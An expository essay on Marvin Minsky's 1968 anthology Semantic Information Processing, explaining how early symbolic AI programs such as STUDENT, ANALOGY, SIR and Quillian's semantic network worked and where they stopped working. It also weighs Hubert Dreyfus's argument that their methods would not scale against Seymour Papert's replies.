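# Minsky's Semantic Information Processing (1968) and Dreyfus's verdict that it would not scale

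## What was Semantic Information Processing, and what did Minsky claim for it?

*Semantic Information Processing* is an anthology of early artificial intelligence research, published by MIT Press in 1968. Its editor, Marvin Minsky, was a mathematician who had co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The book covers five computer programs, which between them answered questions typed in simple English, solved algebra word problems, compared the meanings of words and completed the figure analogies that appear in intelligence tests. In his introduction, Minsky presented this work as steps toward machines with general intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) examined several of the same programs and concluded that they were clever solutions to specially chosen problems, and that their methods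 would not carry over to larger problems.

The dispute conflated three questions: whether these particular programs could scale up, whether people can produce intelligence by writing knowledge into a machine by hand, and, most broadly, whether a digital computer could be intelligent by any method. Answering "no" to the first would not settle the other two.

*Symbolic AI* means building intelligent programs from explicit symbols, facts and rules that people write. *Scaling*, in this dispute, means that a program keeps working when people give it many more facts, or that its method works in much wider domains. Today the word usually refers to training larger neural networks on more data.

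### The field in the 1960s

Minsky thought people underrated computers because of how others described them. In the introduction he complained about the idea that a computer is nothing but an assembly of flip-flops, the two-state switches that hold its binary digits. He wrote that it was equally correct to call it an assembly of "symbol-association and process-controlling elements", and he thought this description healthier. Symbolic AI shares this outlook, focusing on how a program handles symbols, goals and relations rather than on the switches underneath.

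In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a preface to the laboratory's old memos, Minsky (1983) recalled that he and his colleague John McCarthy were both "obsessed" with how a mind does common-sense reasoning. McCarthy wanted logical and mathematical foundations for it, while Minsky was more interested in heuristics, the rules of thumb that limit the search for a solution. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the work from about 1963, and Minsky remembered the next ten years as a golden age. He also recalled that the group was deliberately "unscholarly", assuming that whatever they did was probably new.

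The wider field had fewer successes. The journal's introductory note to Minsky's 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described the field as being in its "starting transient", with many varied and independent efforts. Some of the most ambitious of those efforts then stalled. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The US government cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Theorem-proving programs had also fallen short of their builders' expectations.

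Minsky conceded that both projects had failed. He called them "premature attempts to handle complex formalisms without also representing their meaning," in a passage that Dreyfus quotes and calls accurate. A translation program of the period might have a dictionary and a grammar but no information about the things the words stood for, so it had little basis for choosing when a word had two senses. The cure, if Minsky was right, was to give programs some representation of meaning, hence the "semantic" in the book's title.

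M. B. M. (1970), reviewing *Semantic Information Processing* for the *Review of Metaphysics*, summarised the three avenues that AI research had followed: systems that organise themselves, working models of human psychology, and "heuristic" machines whose builders felt no obligation to make them resemble people. Minsky's group took the last. Minsky explained that researchers on this route might have to build some intelligent systems that worked, "based if necessary on ad hoc mechanisms", before they could design more economical ones. An ad hoc solution works only because of special features of the problem chosen. "Ad hoc" later became Dreyfus's main term of complaint, but Minsky had already used the phrase and defended the practice as a stage to pass through.

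### What the book contained

The Computer History Museum's page on *Semantic Information Processing* gives the table of contents. The chapters are these:

| Author | Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky | Introduction | The state of the field and the case for knowledge |
| Bertram Raphael | SIR: A Computer Program for Semantic Information Retrieval | A program that builds a model from statements in English and answers questions from it |
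| Daniel Bobrow | Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem-Solving System | STUDENT, a program that turns algebra word problems into equations |
| M. Ross Quillian | Semantic Memory | A network of word meanings, and a program that compares two words by searching it |
| Thomas Evans | A Program for Solution of Geometry-Analogy Intelligence Test Questions | ANALOGY, a program for "A is to B as C is to ?" problems with figures |
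| Fischer Black | A Deductive Question-Answering System | A program that answers questions by logical deduction without deducing forever |
| John McCarthy | Programs with Common Sense | A proposal for a program that would reason from everyday facts |
| Marvin Minsky | Descriptive Languages and Problem Solving | A general essay |
| Marvin Minsky | Matter, Mind, and Models | An essay on why people hold the views they do about consciousness and free will |

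Minsky's students wrote the core of the book. The chapters by Raphael, Bobrow and Evans began as doctoral theses at MIT, and the library record for Bobrow (1964), *Natural language input for a computer problem solving system*, lists Minsky as advisor.

Quillian wrote his thesis elsewhere, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Herbert Simon chaired his committee and Allen Newell sat on it. Simon and Newell led the rival school that built programs as models of human thinking. Quillian published the work as *Semantic Memory* (1966), a report of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and thanked Bobrow, who by then worked there, for his help in the later stages. He asked, as a psychologist would, what would be a reasonable view of how a person's memory organises the meanings of words. He also criticised earlier programs, including one in the anthology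 itself. Most had not been primarily concerned with long-term memory, he wrote, and Raphael's SIR created only "a small specialized memory" from the sentences typed into it. Further progress in problem solving and language, he wrote, would "surely require programs that develop and interact with large memories."

McCarthy's chapter is the other exception, because it reports no working program. It belongs in the book as a statement of the aim. It is a version of a 1958 paper in which he proposed to write everyday knowledge as sentences in a formal logical language and have a program draw conclusions from them.

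Most of this work was several years old when the book came out. Dreyfus said all of it was finished in 1964 or earlier, and he emphasized the lack of further reports. That date fits the MIT theses but not Quillian's work, since Quillian wrote in his October 1966 report that the research was continuing.

### The argument of the introduction

Dreyfus quoted long passages of Minsky's introduction in his own book to argue with them, and this report quotes the introduction from there. In it, Minsky defends narrow programs, offers a theory of what intelligence needs, gives a numerical estimate and makes some frank admissions.

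Minsky began his defence with a fault he found in the programs of the 1950s. Each worked only on its own specialty, and "there was no way to combine two different problem-solvers." He allowed that the new programs might still have this fault, but said that the people writing them had stopped ignoring the problem and had made it their chief concern. He therefore claimed, first, that the programs' narrow ranges of application did "not indicate lack of progress toward generality", because the programs were "steps toward ways to handle knowledge." On this view, readers should judge the method, and the range of problems a program could solve at the time was a poor guide to it. The publisher's description, which AbeBooks carries on its page for *Semantic Information Processing*, makes the same point. It grants that each program has "serious limitations" but says that the methods matter much more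 than the particular achievements.

This defence is reasonable but incomplete. If narrowness is not evidence against progress, something else has to be evidence for progress, and the obvious candidate is a later program that applies the same method to a wider range of problems. Minsky seems to have accepted this, since the last of five questions he once suggested for evaluating such programs was how people could extend them to larger domains of competence.

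His second claim was that there could be no intelligence without "a highly organized body of knowledge, models, and processes." He was arguing against what he saw as an old habit of attributing intelligence to a separate ingredient, such as consciousness, insight or gestalt, which he said only named the problem. In his view, very intelligent people are good at solving problems partly because they have superior heuristics for managing what they know and partly because of how that knowledge is structured, and he doubted that anyone could separate the two. This emphasis on knowledge became something like the doctrine of the MIT laboratory. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert later contrasted it with a "power strategy" of seeking intelligence through faster computers or better general methods of search and deduction. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes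 the whole field as having moved from power to knowledge.

### A hundred thousand facts

In the introduction, Minsky estimated how much knowledge intelligence would need and explained how he reached his estimate.

Minsky set specialised learning aside and tried to list what a person needs for ordinary common sense. He began with the geometrical and mechanical properties of things and of space, and the uses and properties of a few thousand objects. He then allowed for hundreds of facts about hundreds of people, thousands about tens of people, and tens about thousands of people, plus hundreds of facts about hundreds of organisations. He did not multiply these figures, but if "hundreds" means one hundred and so on, each product is about ten thousand.

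Next he asked how long the list could get. He found that categories came quickly at first, then with more and more difficulty. His impression, "for what it's worth", was that one could not find ten areas with more than ten thousand "links" each, a hundred things that one knows a thousand things about, or a thousand things with a full hundred new links each. Each pair of numbers multiplies to 100,000, and he estimated that a machine would need on the order of a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to show ordinary good sense. A million, "if properly organized, should be enough for a very great intelligence." Anyone unconvinced could multiply the figures by ten, which gives one million for good sense and ten million for very great intelligence.

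Minsky based this estimate on introspection and simple arithmetic, and he hardly pretended otherwise. The arithmetic is loose. Someone who knows nine subjects with ten thousand links each, ninety more with a thousand each, and nine hundred more with a hundred each would stay within all three of his limits but have 270,000 links. His offer to multiply the estimate by ten easily covers the discrepancy. A more serious problem is that he moved between "facts", "links" and "elements of knowledge" without saying what counts as one. He also took for granted that common sense comes in countable pieces, an assumption Dreyfus attacked at length.

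Dreyfus reports the larger figure as sufficient in one place and necessary in another. In the long passage, a million elements "should be enough", on the large condition that someone organises them properly. Elsewhere, Dreyfus has Minsky saying that a million facts "would be necessary for great intelligence."

On any reading, the programs in the book fell far short of ordinary good sense. Minsky estimated that Quillian's program contained a few hundred facts, and Dreyfus counted only 50 to 60 words that it defined. Ordinary good sense would therefore require several hundred times as many facts.

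### What Minsky admitted

Minsky wrote that the programs in the book worked best when given "exactly the necessary facts" and would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow." He did not suggest that one could simply type in the remaining facts. Minsky, the programs' chief advocate, was thus saying directly, four years before Dreyfus's book, that they would not scale as they stood.

Minsky was agnostic about Quillian's method, which looked the most general. Nobody yet knew enough about how powerful it would be with "a more substantial knowledge bank."

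Minsky also saw that it is difficult to find one system for classifying knowledge that serves many kinds of problem, and that even a plausible thesaurus for a single field takes immense effort. Worse, any scheme for retrieving facts commits its designer to certain categories, and concepts that turn up later may not fit them. He granted that these difficulties might tempt a reader to give up on building an intelligent machine around an elaborate classification of knowledge, but he warned that the alternative temptation, "to seek a fountain of pure intelligence", was far more deadly.

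These admissions are hard to reconcile with the second claim. Minsky held that intelligence requires a great deal of knowledge, but also that his best examples would get worse as their knowledge grew. The two views are compatible only if somebody finds a way to organise the facts so that a program can reach the relevant ones quickly. Minsky included the condition "if properly organized", but the introduction gives no method for meeting it.

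### Bolder statements elsewhere

Minsky's best-known predictions come from other publications, and it is easy to read them back into the anthology.

In a September 1966 article on artificial intelligence for *Scientific American*, Minsky said of Bobrow's STUDENT that "it understands English." Bobrow had been more careful in his thesis, where he put "understands" in quotation marks and defined it narrowly, saying that a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on what they contain. Dreyfus pointed out that Minsky had dropped the quotation marks.

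In the same article, Minsky predicted that once people devise programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin." Dreyfus quoted this passage but left out a sentence from the middle, which appears in *Scientific American*'s reprint, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. In that sentence, Minsky says that the present programs are "not quite smart enough for this purpose" and can only improve programs much simpler than themselves. Dreyfus did keep a later remark that it was hard to say how close the threshold was. Still, the omission made Minsky look less guarded than he had been, which is a reason for some care with the other Minsky passages quoted from Dreyfus.

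Minsky made his boldest forecast in his 1967 textbook on the theory of computation, and Muehlhauser gives the context. Minsky listed the beginnings already made, such as machines that play games or handle ordinary-language expressions. He then said he was convinced that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would still be beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." Six years earlier he had said only that machines *may* surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

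People often attribute to Minsky the even more extravagant prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. The quote comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, and Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the reporter, who also misspelled the name of the robot in the article and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

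Minsky did make the 1967 forecast, and it was optimistic but not eccentric. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer.

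## How did the programs work, and where did each one stop?

STUDENT, ANALOGY, SIR and Quillian's network of word meanings, four of the five programs in the anthology, show what Minsky meant when he called them steps toward ways of handling knowledge. The researchers who wrote them were fairly open about where the programs stopped working.

### STUDENT: from English to equations

Bobrow chose algebra because it already had two things a program needs to answer questions in English: a form for storing what the sentences mean and a method for getting answers from it. Nobody had either for most subjects. The relevant meaning of an algebra problem is a set of equations, and mathematicians had long ago developed standard procedures for solving them. The remaining task was to translate the English into equations.

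In one of his examples, the user states that two numbers add up to 111 and that one is consecutive to the other, and asks for both. STUDENT handled it in four steps:

1. It replaced "two numbers", which does not name any single unknown, with "one of the numbers and the other number".
2. It broke the text into kernel sentences, which are simple sentences that each state one relation. Here one gives the sum, one says that the numbers are consecutive, and one asks for the answers.
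3. It translated certain words into arithmetic. "Is" became an equals sign, "sum" became addition, and "consecutive to" became "1 plus". Each phrase left over became the name of an unknown.
4. It solved the resulting equations.

If x stands for "one of the numbers" and y for "the other number", the equations are:

x = 1 + y

x + y = 111

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 2y + 1 = 111, so y is 55 and x is 56. STUDENT printed both answers in slightly odd English ("the one of the numbers is 56") because it put the name of each unknown back into a sentence.

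Some problems leave out a fact that readers are expected to know. In one example, the distance from New York to Los Angeles is 3,000 miles, a jet averages 600 miles per hour, and the user wants to know how long the flight takes. The problem does not state that distance equals speed multiplied by time. STUDENT reported that its equations were insufficient, then retrieved this one from a store of general facts, along with an irrelevant equation relating distance to gallons of gas. To apply the first equation, it had to assume that "speed" in the store meant the same as "average speed of jet plane" in the problem, and likewise for distance and time. It printed these assumptions and then the answer, five hours. When the stored facts did not help, the program prompted the user for more information.

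Bobrow took problems from first-year high school textbooks and transcribed them into the restricted English that STUDENT accepted. He reported that on an IBM 7094, a large computer of the time, the program answered most of the questions it could handle at least as fast as a person could. One was a problem about the ages of Bill, his father and his father's uncle, which many adults would want to work out on paper. The speed comparison covers only problems that STUDENT could handle after a person had reworded them.

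STUDENT used phrases as the names of unknowns, so a writer had to refer to a quantity by the same phrase every time. If someone wrote "the speed of the plane" in one sentence and "how fast the jet flies" in the next, the program would have treated them as two unknowns. The assumptions in the jet problem partly solved this by letting the program match a general term to a longer phrase that contained it.

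STUDENT could also misread words that signalled arithmetic. It always treated "times" as multiplication, so it would read "the number of times I went to the movies" as the product of "number of" and "I went to the movies". A programmer could add a rule for that phrase, but the program had no information about cinemas, or about what one can count, that would have ruled out such readings in general.

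### ANALOGY: finding the rule that loses least

ANALOGY solved puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, gave several reasons for choosing them, including that colleges used such puzzles in admissions tests and that many people thought they required intelligence.

Evans's program worked from descriptions he made by hand, not from the drawings themselves. Each line was described by a list of coordinates and curvatures. He thought that a fairly simple line-tracing program could produce these descriptions from a scanner. This seems fair, since the descriptions don't include what the lines depict.

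In his main worked example, figure A shows a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C has different shapes in the same arrangement as A, with a Z inside a larger shape and a dot above.

The first half of the program divided each figure into parts and worked out how the parts were related. For example, to test whether a rectangle was inside a triangle, it drew a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counted how often the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant the rectangle was inside. The program also looked for parts that matched between figures, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size. The results went onto punched cards, typically 15 to 20 per problem, which were the input to the second half.

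The second half of the program wrote a rule for turning A into B, in this case to remove the dot and move the rectangle from inside the triangle to the left of it. This rule did not apply to figure C, which contained no triangle or rectangle. The program therefore dropped details from the rule until it would turn A into B and also turn C into one of the answer figures. It tried this for each answer and picked the one whose rule had kept the most detail.

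The five answer figures show why this works:

| Answer | What it shows | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three parts of C, unchanged | Fails, because no part has gone |
| 2 | The Z to the left of the larger shape, no dot | Keeps both the removal and the move |
| 3 | The Z still inside the larger shape, no dot | Has to drop the move |
| 4 | The dot above the larger shape, no Z | Has to drop the move and which part to remove |
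| 5 | The Z alone | Fails, because two parts have gone |

Answer 2 needs the least weakening. The last step is necessary because a weak enough rule will fit almost anything. Evans noted that some candidate rules had nearly all their distinguishing detail "washed out".

The program's main method ruled out answers 1 and 5 because it required the step from C to the answer to add, remove and match the same numbers of parts as the step from A to B. Evans said that a large majority of the questions in the tests he used met this condition, and that nearly all would if the program were better at dividing figures into parts.

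ANALOGY could separate a triangle and a rectangle that overlapped in figure A if both shapes appeared on their own in figure B, because it then had something to search for. It reached its limit when no other figure showed the parts separately. It then had no basis for choosing one division over another, though a person would usually see the "right" one at once. Evans suggested a heuristic of preferring the division with the most symmetrical pieces, but he had not built it in.

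The second half of ANALOGY is probably the best support in the book for Minsky's claim that the methods mattered more than the achievements. It did not use the meanings of "inside" or "above", and Evans deliberately kept it free of geometry. In principle, it could compare any two lists of parts and relations. Someone would still have to decide which parts and relations to list, and in ANALOGY that decision was built into the first half.

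### SIR: chaining facts together

SIR (Semantic Information Retriever) had no built-in subject matter such as algebra or geometry. It began with no facts about particular things and built up a store of them from what the user typed (Raphael, 1964). It recognised sentences by comparing them with a fixed list of patterns, such as "X is part of Y", and each pattern triggered a particular subprogram. Raphael saw this pattern matching as a way to get past the language problem so that he could study how to store and retrieve facts.

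SIR handled only a few relations. A thing could belong to a class, a class could be included in another class, and one thing could be part of another, own another, or be to the left or right of another. SIR stored each fact as a pair of links. Given "every boy is a person", it added a link from BOY to PERSON and another from PERSON to BOY, so that it could search from either end. A link could also carry a number, as in "there are two hands on each person".

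Raphael's opening example shows how the program combined these links. The user told SIR that every boy is a person, that a finger is part of a hand, and that each person has two hands, and then asked how many fingers John has. SIR replied that it could not determine whether a finger was part of John. The user added that John is a boy and repeated the question, and SIR prompted the user for the number of fingers per hand. When the user entered 5, SIR answered 10. It had followed one chain of links from John to boy to person and another from finger to hand to person, and multiplied the numbers along the second chain.

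SIR could also use its stored facts to interpret an ambiguous word such as "has", which can indicate either a part or a possession. When it had stored that chains are parts of bicycles and that John, a person, owns a chain, it interpreted "Dick has a chain" as ownership because Dick was also a person. For "the cuckoo-clock has a chain", no stored fact settled the meaning, so SIR prompted the user to rephrase. Raphael pointed out that the order of the conversation mattered, since SIR would have misinterpreted the sentence about Dick if the one about John had come later.

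SIR handled exceptions by checking what it had stored about an individual before checking the individual's classes. When told that every hand has five fingers, every person has two hands and Tom is a boy with nine fingers, it gave nine for Tom and ten for Harry, another boy, about whom it had no specific facts. This is how people usually treat general statements, but it departs from standard logic, in which "every" allows no exceptions. Raphael acknowledged that the stored facts and the rules of deduction might together be inconsistent, so the answer to a question could depend on which rule the program tried first.

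The main difficulty with SIR was adding relations, because each had its own subprogram and many of them affected one another. For example, if a user told SIR that an engine is part of every car and that Mary owns a car, it could not infer that Mary owns an engine, because nobody had written code connecting ownership with parts. To add a relation, a programmer had to find every existing relation that interacted with it and change each one's subprogram. Raphael called this a "formidable reprogramming task" and thought SIR was already close to the point of diminishing returns.

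His remedy was a more general system he named SIR1. It would replace the separate subprograms with a single procedure for proving statements in formal logic, and a programmer would describe each relation in a few axioms. One added statement would then connect parts with ownership. He worked out the formal system in some detail but had not yet built the proof program it required.

SIR1 would have made new relations much easier to write, but it would still have had to search through chains of items. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of items, and Raphael wrote that no change of representation could avoid this. SIR already took about a second per statement and filled almost all of the computer's memory. He had a routine that deleted links the program could work out from others. In one example it removed more than half of them without losing any answers, but some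 questions then took significantly longer. He still expected a large version to become practical. Many relations, such as space and time, hardly interact, so a program could search them separately. It could also search from both ends of a chain at once, and computers were getting faster. These are sensible suggestions, but he had not tested them on a large store of facts.

### Quillian's network of word meanings

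A semantic network stores knowledge by representing concepts as nodes and their relations as labelled links. SIR's linked words are a small example. Quillian wanted a network large enough to represent the meanings of ordinary words, and he took most of his material from dictionaries.

In his network, each meaning of a word had one main node, which he called a type node, at the head of its definition. Each word in the definition was a token node that pointed to the type node for its own meaning. This resembles a dictionary in which every word of every definition points to its own entry. Labels on the links within a definition marked that something belongs to a larger class, that one word modifies another, or that a word is the subject or object of a relation.

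The full meaning of a word therefore has no obvious boundary. Starting from "plant", one can go to the words in its definition, then to the words in their definitions, and so on until there are no new words to reach. Quillian accepted this, remarking that a person asked to say everything they know about machines could go on for days, starting with obvious facts and getting to remote ones like the stop on a typewriter carriage.

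To compare two words, the program alternated between searching outward from one and from the other. It marked each node it reached with that search's starting word and the previous node. When it reached a node already marked from the other word, it could follow the marks back to recover both paths. A separate program then turned the paths into simple English.

For "cry" and "comfort", the searches met at "sad". The program reported that to cry is, among other things, to make a sad sound, and that to comfort can be to make something "less sad". This also selected one of the several senses the dictionary gives for each word. When it compared "plant" with "live", the program found the obvious link, that a plant is a live structure, but also that a plant gets food from the air and that food is what a being must take in to keep living. The second path joined the definition of "plant" to the definition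 of "food", so it expressed a connection that nobody had entered directly. Quillian reasonably called this a kind of inference, though he admitted that he did not yet have output conclusively showing that the program could make complicated ones.

He had tested only a few networks, built from a total of 50 or 60 definitions, and for lack of space he loaded no more than twenty definitions at a time. The published comparisons are a selection from the program's results. Each pair of words usually produced five or six results, most of them trivial variations on a couple of basic ones.

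Quillian calculated that a network of 850 words would have about 360,000 pairs to compare and that, at ten connections per pair, the program could produce over three and a half million short pieces of text. But he could not fit 850 definitions in the main memory of the computers of the day. According to a note added later, almost all of the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary, had by then been encoded but not yet run.

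More memory would have solved only part of the problem. Quillian estimated that in a complete network each node would lead to at least three others, which gives more than 88,000 paths of up to ten steps from a single word. His program followed every branch without preference and stopped after a set number of nodes, such as 400. At three branches per node, a search of 400 nodes gets only about five steps from one starting word. Quillian expected a larger network to provide more connections close to the starting words, so a short search might still find good ones. He also said that the program might need better direction about where to look, and the networks were too small to assess the one heuristic he had added for this.

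He had hoped to hand-code only a few words, then have the program read the definitions of further words and add them to the network itself. After two years he concluded that this was "much too difficult" for the time. In one of his examples, "After the strike, the president sent him away," a reader takes "strike" to mean a labour dispute. Changing "president" to "umpire" makes it a baseball term, and most readers would not notice that they had made a choice. So a trained person continued to encode the definitions, choosing the intended sense of every word in them.

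### What the four limits have in common

In all four projects, people did much of the interpreting before the program started. Bobrow put textbook problems into English that STUDENT could parse, and Quillian's coder decided which sense of each word a definition used. Evans chose the relations that ANALOGY would look for, and Raphael did the same for SIR. The programs then worked from what they had been given, and some of their answers were not obvious in advance. But they usually could not produce a new interpretation when a case called for one, as with an unfamiliar use of "times" or a drawing with no clear division into parts.

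Bobrow proposed judging such systems by how easily one could extend them. In the best case, a user could explain the new material in English. Failing that, someone would have to write additional programs, and in the worst case, any change would mean reprogramming the whole system. Users could add facts to SIR in English if those facts used its existing relations, but adding a new relation came close to reprogramming the whole system.

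Overcoming some of these limits mainly took more labour, since a programmer could always give STUDENT another idiom or ANALOGY another way to divide a figure. But adding facts to SIR or Quillian's network made the search problem worse, because each new fact gave the program more paths to search.

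## Why did Dreyfus say the results would not scale, and what was the reply?

Dreyfus had two arguments, and a critic can accept the first and reject the second. The first was empirical. He looked at what the programs did and at what came after them, and found no sign that they were becoming more general. The second was philosophical. He argued that nobody can break everyday understanding down into separate facts for a computer to store, which would be a problem for better programs too.

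Dreyfus worked on both for several years, so his critics replied to different versions. The earliest was *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied to that paper and two later articles, four years before *What Computers Can't Do* came out. He complained, among much else, that Dreyfus relied on very early programs and ignored the work of Bobrow, Evans and Quillian. Dreyfus discussed all three in the book and thanked Papert, among others, for making it harder to dismiss.

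### The record of the programs

Minsky had suggested five questions for evaluating the programs: why the researcher chose the problem, how the program works, what its limits are, what it achieves, and how people could extend it to larger domains. Dreyfus used all five to evaluate STUDENT, then discussed ANALOGY and Quillian's network more loosely.

Dreyfus's answer to the first question, why Bobrow chose algebra, contained most of his criticism. He thought that ambiguity was the main obstacle to processing natural language, and that Bobrow had picked a subject in which it hardly arose. The pieces of the sentences in an algebra problem have to fit into equations that have a solution, which helps a program choose between two readings of a sentence. Ordinary conversation has no similar constraint to help the program choose.

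Minsky had also praised STUDENT's "learning potential", because once someone told it that distance equals speed times time, it could solve a large new class of problems. Dreyfus replied that the program had learned nothing and just had another equation to plug numbers into. He was right that this is a long way from understanding motion, but the equation did extend what the program could do without any reprogramming. The new problems were still only algebra problems, though, and Minsky's fifth question was about larger domains.

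Dreyfus called ANALOGY "masterful". Evans had sketched a more general version, with a richer way of describing objects and perhaps the ability to improve its own rules, but had warned that this might be very difficult. Dreyfus found no later publication on it. He thought Minsky was confident anyway because Minsky believed that all analogical reasoning involves rules of the same general kind. If people solved analogies as ANALOGY did, there would be good reason to expect the method to improve, but Dreyfus denied that they do. He quoted the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim's description of a person looking at one of these puzzles, in which the figures are confusing at first, then a simple arrangement suddenly stands out and the rest falls into place around it.

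This appeal to introspection is weak evidence about ANALOGY's prospects. Papert had already objected to such appeals, arguing that we can learn little about how the brain works from our impression of how we think, and nothing about how a machine must work to get the same result.

Dreyfus found Quillian's program the most interesting of the three because it was the most general. He asked whether its database would grow "linearly or exponentially with additional entries". If growth were linear, each new definition would add about the same amount of data, but if it were exponential, each would multiply the total, which would soon exceed any computer's capacity. Dreyfus found no answer, and said that if the data grew too fast, Quillian's work would be evidence against the whole approach.

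Quillian's design suggests that Dreyfus was right to worry about scale, but that the problem was more in search than in storage. A new definition adds only its own nodes and links, so storage should grow roughly linearly, while the number of paths multiplies with every further step of a search.

The chapter has no detailed analysis of SIR, although Raphael's own doubts about extending it would have suited Dreyfus's case.

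In each case, Dreyfus saw a researcher find an ad hoc solution to a restricted problem, report it cautiously, and then present it as the first step toward a general method. No general method had followed, though he put the time elapsed at five years in some places and seven in another. He called the mistake of treating a limited success as evidence that more of the same would achieve the rest the "first-step fallacy", adapting a phrase of Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Bar-Hillel had argued that getting a computer to do something a little is much easier than getting it from there to doing it well. Dreyfus thought this too generous, because a step is progress only if it goes in the right direction, and he suspected that these programs were going the opposite way.

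The fallacy is real, but a few years without a successor is weak evidence that a method has failed. Papert thought it "almost perverse" to attach any importance to the failures of such small experiments, each of which had taken far less programming than a new programming language does. He blamed the programs' limits mostly on a shortage of money and skilled people. He also compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes and their successors worked on specialised problems, work that an outsider might mistake for stagnation.

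If the experiments were too small for their failures to mean much, as this defence holds, the same is true of their successes, on which Minsky had relied heavily.

### Finding the relevant facts

Minsky estimated that ordinary good sense would take about a hundred thousand facts. This led Dreyfus to the large database problem, which is how to store so many facts in a way that lets a program find the relevant ones in a reasonable time.

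Papert thought that Dreyfus, in his early papers, had exaggerated this problem by assuming that a computer must read through a list item by item. Nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find one name, because the names are in alphabetical order. Programmers also had methods such as hash coding, which uses an item's name to calculate where to store it. Dreyfus seems to have accepted this, since in *What Computers Can't Do* he mentions hash coding and allows that such techniques may one day give access to vast stores of information.

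But these techniques work best when a program already has a name to look up, and a program looking for whatever matters in the current situation doesn't have one. Papert admitted something close to this when he said that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could search a long list for the entries most similar to a given one.

Dreyfus suspected that people never face this problem, because it arises only if knowledge consists of separate facts. He called this view of knowledge the ontological assumption, the belief that everything essential to intelligent behaviour can be analysed into independent elements, each with a definite meaning outside any context. He traced it from Plato through Leibniz to the early Wittgenstein. He thought AI researchers took it for granted partly because a digital computer has to receive its data in discrete pieces.

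Dreyfus found a clear example in McCarthy's chapter of the anthology. McCarthy treated "I am at home" as a fact about a situation, and defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at one instant. Dreyfus pointed out that people can be at home while out in the backyard. They can also stand inside a house they own without being at home, if they have not moved their furniture in yet. Being at home depends on institutions such as owning and renting, which no description of the positions of bodies will capture. A programmer could add facts about ownership and furniture, but Dreyfus doubted that the additions would ever end.

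### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel had used this sentence to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. A boy named John is looking for his toy box and finds it in "the pen". A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen. Human readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could do this in general, since the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite.

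Minsky proposed giving the program enough common-sense physics to infer that the box was unlikely to be in a fountain pen. Dreyfus accepted this as far as it went, and he corrected Bar-Hillel by noting that a program would not have to store infinitely many facts if it could derive new ones from rules. But Dreyfus argued that if someone in a James Bond film whispers that the box is in the pen, the box may well be something tiny hidden in a fountain pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens are then not enough to determine which kind of pen is meant.

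From this he built an argument that applies to any program working from separate facts:

1. To interpret the sentence, the program has to know what kind of situation it is dealing with, such as a home or a spy film.
2. It can recognise the situation only from further facts, such as what people are wearing and doing.
3. There are countless facts it could consider, including the number of insects in the room. It has to select the ones that matter and work out what they mean.
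4. Both tasks depend on a wider situation, which the program again has to recognise from facts.

The regress would end if some facts had the same significance in every situation, but Dreyfus said nobody had found any. It would also end if the program could start from the widest context, human life in general. He saw no way to do this either, because human interests determine which features of human life are worth noticing. He thought people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation. They carry over expectations from the previous moment and adjust them as things change.

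Papert had answered an earlier version of this argument. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a computer would be caught in a circle. Papert compared this to a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither equation alone determines x or y, but adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, which works because the definition also states that the factorial of 0 is 1.

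This answers the charge of circularity, because a program can work out the words and the context together. STUDENT did a little of this when it relied on every story turning into equations. The reply is weaker against the regress in Dreyfus's 1972 book. Someone has already chosen the unknowns in Papert's equations, but in the pen example an unexpected fact can turn out to matter. The definition of the factorial works because it has a fixed starting point, and Dreyfus denied that understanding has one.

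### Bodies and needs

Dreyfus thought people can tell what matters because they have bodies and needs. A chair makes sense to creatures who have bodies of a certain shape, get tired, and customarily use furniture. A programmer could give a computer a list of goals, but the computer would have to consult the list at set points, whereas a person's concerns affect what they notice all the time. People also don't start with a complete list. Before a man falls in love, he doesn't need that particular woman, but afterwards he does, and he feels he had lacked her all along. Dreyfus concluded that a digital machine, which moves from one definite state to another, could not simulate needs that become definite only when something satisfies them.

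The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973, objected that Dreyfus had confused what it takes to solve a problem with how solving it feels. Williams argued that telling the essential from the inessential is part of what solving a complex problem means, so saying that machines cannot do it only repeats the claim that they cannot solve such problems. A machine may well be unable to experience a pattern falling into place, but in his view Dreyfus had not shown that it would need to.

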